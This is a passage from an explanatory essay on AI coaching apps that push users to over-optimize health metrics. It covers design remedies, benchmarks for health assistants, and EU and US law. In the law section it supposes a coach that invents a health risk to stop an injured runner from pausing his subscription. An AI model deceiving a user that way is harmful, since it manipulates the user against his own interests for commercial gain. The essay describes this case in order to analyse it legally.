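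A review should also offer the user real alternatives. Gulotta and colleagues cite a study of home thermostats in which the system suggested a comfortable schedule, an energy-saving one and a balanced one, and let the user choose. People who used it saved more energy than those who didn't. A coach could offer a higher target, the same target, a lower one or none at all. Users of Google's coach can already leave a fitness plan at any time, but the button is at the bottom of the plan's details, where someone who has never considered quitting may not see it.

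Another option is to replace a minimum with a range. In the earlier invented example about steps, anything from 5,000 to 8,000 a day was nearly as good as the best possible total, so "5,000 to 8,000" would be a better target than "at least 10,000". The closest evidence comes from heart patients. *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD* (Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues, 2026) cites research on rehabilitation in which safe training zones reassured people who were afraid to exercise and also reduced the risk of overexertion. But patients in rehabilitation have a medical reason for an upper limit. A coach would have to guess at a healthy walker's limit, and its guess could hold back a woman training for a trek. Some users would also treat the top of the range as the new target.

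### Building in slack

Planned slack has better experimental support. Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu published experiments in 2017 on what they call emergency reserves. In one, people had a goal for how many days in a week they would do a tedious online task. One group's goal was all seven days, another's was any five, and a third's was seven with two emergency days they could skip if necessary. The third goal was no harder than the five-day goal, yet about half of that group met it, compared with roughly a quarter of the five-day group and a fifth of the strict seven-day group.

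Sharif and Shu argue that people are somewhat reluctant to use up a reserve, so they keep going when they could skip, but a single bad day doesn't end their attempt. A reserve would help somebody who tends to give up after breaking a streak. It might not help the runner with the painful shin, who might hoard his emergency days just as he guards his streak. A coach could prevent this by using one automatically whenever he reports an injury. The experiment measured whether people completed the task, not whether they would have been better off stopping.

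### Hiding or reframing the score

An app could hide a score, show it once a week, or reveal it only on request. In Etkin's experiment with taped pedometers, students who couldn't see their steps enjoyed walking more but walked less. For someone who already walks enough, that might be a good trade-off.

Companies could also keep the number and change what they tell users it is for. *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’* (Hollis, 2018) reports two experiments that tested this. In the first, participants took an exam while a device appeared to monitor their stress. The instructions told one group that the device was for reducing stress, another that it was for reducing stress with a relaxation technique, and a third that it was for gaining accurate self-knowledge. A comparison group saw no goal. In the second experiment, two groups recorded their moods in an app for 21 days. The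 app encouraged one group to become more positive and the other to understand themselves better. A third group only answered surveys before and after.

Hollis expected the improvement goals to backfire, because earlier research had found that trying to feel happier can make people feel worse. But well-being did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. People with the self-knowledge goal felt more successful and engaged more with the trackers. That gives companies a commercial reason to describe metrics as information rather than targets, but it isn't evidence that doing so protects users. Mood may also be a special case, since people can't raise a mood rating simply by walking more, as they can a step count.

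### Stopping rules

Under a stopping rule, the coach stops pushing a metric when a warning sign appears, such as pain that lasts several days, skipped meals or repeated exercise around midnight. The coach and the user can agree on the signs in advance, which makes the rule less paternalistic than an unexpected refusal.

A person's own report should be able to trigger the rule even if her scores look excellent. Dai and colleagues asked eight heart patients aged 64 to 82 to keep a diary of their tracking for seven days and then interviewed them. The patients put bodily sensations first and used their metrics selectively. Dai and colleagues conclude that AI tools should acknowledge what users feel and that experts should be involved for safety. They also cite research in which patients would rather get specific alerts about unusual changes than constant feedback. Eight volunteers can't represent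 heart patients in general, but they show that people can use a tracker through years of illness without deferring to it.

Any rule will also produce false alarms. Suppose that 1% of a coach's 100,000 users are seriously harming themselves in pursuit of a metric. Suppose also that the rule catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously harming themselves | 800 | 200 |
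| Everyone else | 4,950 | 94,050 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged users, or about 14%, have the problem, so a coach that locked every flagged user out of their plan would be wrong about six times out of seven. Asking a question first is better because it barely inconveniences the other users, and the coach can act more firmly once the answer makes the danger clearer. People with a history of an eating disorder need a different response. Some treat a warning about eating too little as encouragement, so the coach should remove the calorie target and point them towards professional help instead of displaying another number.

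### What benchmarks for health assistants measure

*How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) reviewed eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing AI models, that involve people's own health records. It classified 27,801 test questions and found that 99.5% were about data analysis. Most of these required finding a value or calculating a total or average, as in "What was my step count yesterday?" The remaining 140 or so included all the questions that asked for advice.

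*LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the eight, contains 22,573 questions about a month of records on the diet, sleep, activity and emotions of 100 people. Programs generated the questions and their correct answers. One question asks on how many days a user exceeded both an activity threshold and a sleep threshold. A model can answer it by counting the days, without considering whether the thresholds were worth exceeding. With the records included in the prompt, the best of the 13 models tested answered 59% correctly. Improvement would be welcome, since a coach that miscounts gives bad advice, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could recognize when a target had become harmful.

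The format of the tests is another obstacle. In all the benchmarks that other developers can reuse, the model gives only one reply, so they can't test whether it asks a good question and then uses the answer. One benchmark about glucose data labeled questions that needed clarification "unanswerable". Mirhosseini and Sefidgar also found no tests of how models respond when a person's goals change, although research on self-tracking shows that goals often change. Some test questions make no sense, such as one that asks on how many days the user has slept 519 minutes or less "today".

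Some benchmarks score safety. One on diabetes includes a criterion that advice should carry no risk of emotional, medical or physical harm. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria for another, HealthBench. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar did not examine whether such criteria work, and none of their six question categories covers whether a model notices over-optimization.

Tests of how chatbots affect vulnerable users come closer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health conversations. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behavior. These tests address a different problem, because a runner can be fixated on his streak without being attached to the software that counts it.

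A benchmark for over-optimization could use pairs of users with identical data and different goals, such as two women who both walk for two hours every Sunday. One is training for a trek, while the other has mentioned that she misses lunch with her sister. A good coach would encourage the first and mention the lunches to the second. The pairs matter because a model that told everyone to slow down would get half the cases wrong. The second woman should mention her sister several conversations before the test question, so that the benchmark also tests memory. Developers would still need to decide what counts as a good reply, preferably with help from people who have had similar experiences. End users had directly contributed to only two of the eight benchmarks in the review.

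### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies when the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Another covers systems that distort people's behavior in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Regulators don't have to prove that a company intended to distort anyone's behavior if its system had that effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

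Most metric coaching probably falls outside these bans. A coach that truthfully tells a woman at 11:40 p.m. that she is 300 steps short hasn't deceived her, and the harm is a little lost sleep. A coach that invented a health risk to stop an injured runner from pausing his subscription would come much closer to being banned. A coach that encouraged severe dieting in someone with an eating disorder might also be covered, if a court accepted that the illness was a disability and that the system had exploited it.

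The law is poorly suited to gradual fixation on a metric. According to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, but someone would have to show that the coach had impaired a user's ability to decide and that she wouldn't have become fixated anyway. That would be very hard to prove for a user who bought a tracker because she loves numbers.

In the United States, the rules for a coaching product depend largely on whether it counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which revised its guidance on general wellness products in January 2026, doesn't intend to enforce medical-device requirements for low-risk products sold only for purposes such as fitness, sleep or weight management. The revision gave companies more freedom to offer wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure for wellness purposes. It also allows a wellness product, under certain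 conditions, to suggest that a user see a health professional about an unusual reading, so a company can include some stopping rules without making its coach a medical device.

The FDA's approach depends mainly on what the company claims the product does and how risky the technology is. A coach sold as a way to sleep better can qualify as a wellness product even if its scores keep some users awake, but one sold as a treatment for insomnia can't. A calorie counter marketed for weight management can also qualify, even though some of its users have an eating disorder. The guidance doesn't apply to an assistant that only manages savings or working hours, but the European bans could, since significant harm under the AI Act includes financial harm.
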